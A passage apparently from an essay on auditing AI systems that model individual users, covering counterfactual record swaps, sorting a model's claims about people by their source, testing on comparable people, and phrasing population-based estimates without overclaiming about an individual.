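Counterfactual pairs require no participants. With real records, the auditor can also use controls like those in *Less Is Personal* (2026), which replaces one of a user's records with a similar one from another user, or swaps the whole profile. If the adviser gives Mara the same recommendation with Jonas's history in place of her own, her history probably made no difference. A changed recommendation shows that the history matters, but not that the adviser interpreted it correctly.

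Another check is to trace each claim about a user back to its source. Sun and colleagues sort claims into those the facts state directly, reasonable inferences from the facts, stereotypes, and inventions. "Mara turned down a Saturday shift" might be in her record, while "Mara is ambitious" might come only from her job title. They warn that a model's monitoring of its own claims can mislead, so a person or a different model should do the sorting. The sorting doesn't establish whether a claim is true, because a well-supported claim can be false and an unsupported one can be true by luck.

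Testing the system on similar people who can answer provides stronger evidence, as Earp and colleagues propose for patients. But good results in one setting don't guarantee good results in another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about simulated participants, citing a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who checked only the effects that were significant in people would have trusted the models far too much.

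If the only evidence comes from other people, the system should present its estimate as a statement about those people. For example, survey data can support telling a patient's family that most people in this situation refuse the treatment, which may be useful to them. The same data can't show whether the patient is an exception, so the system shouldn't say "Your mother would refuse the treatment."
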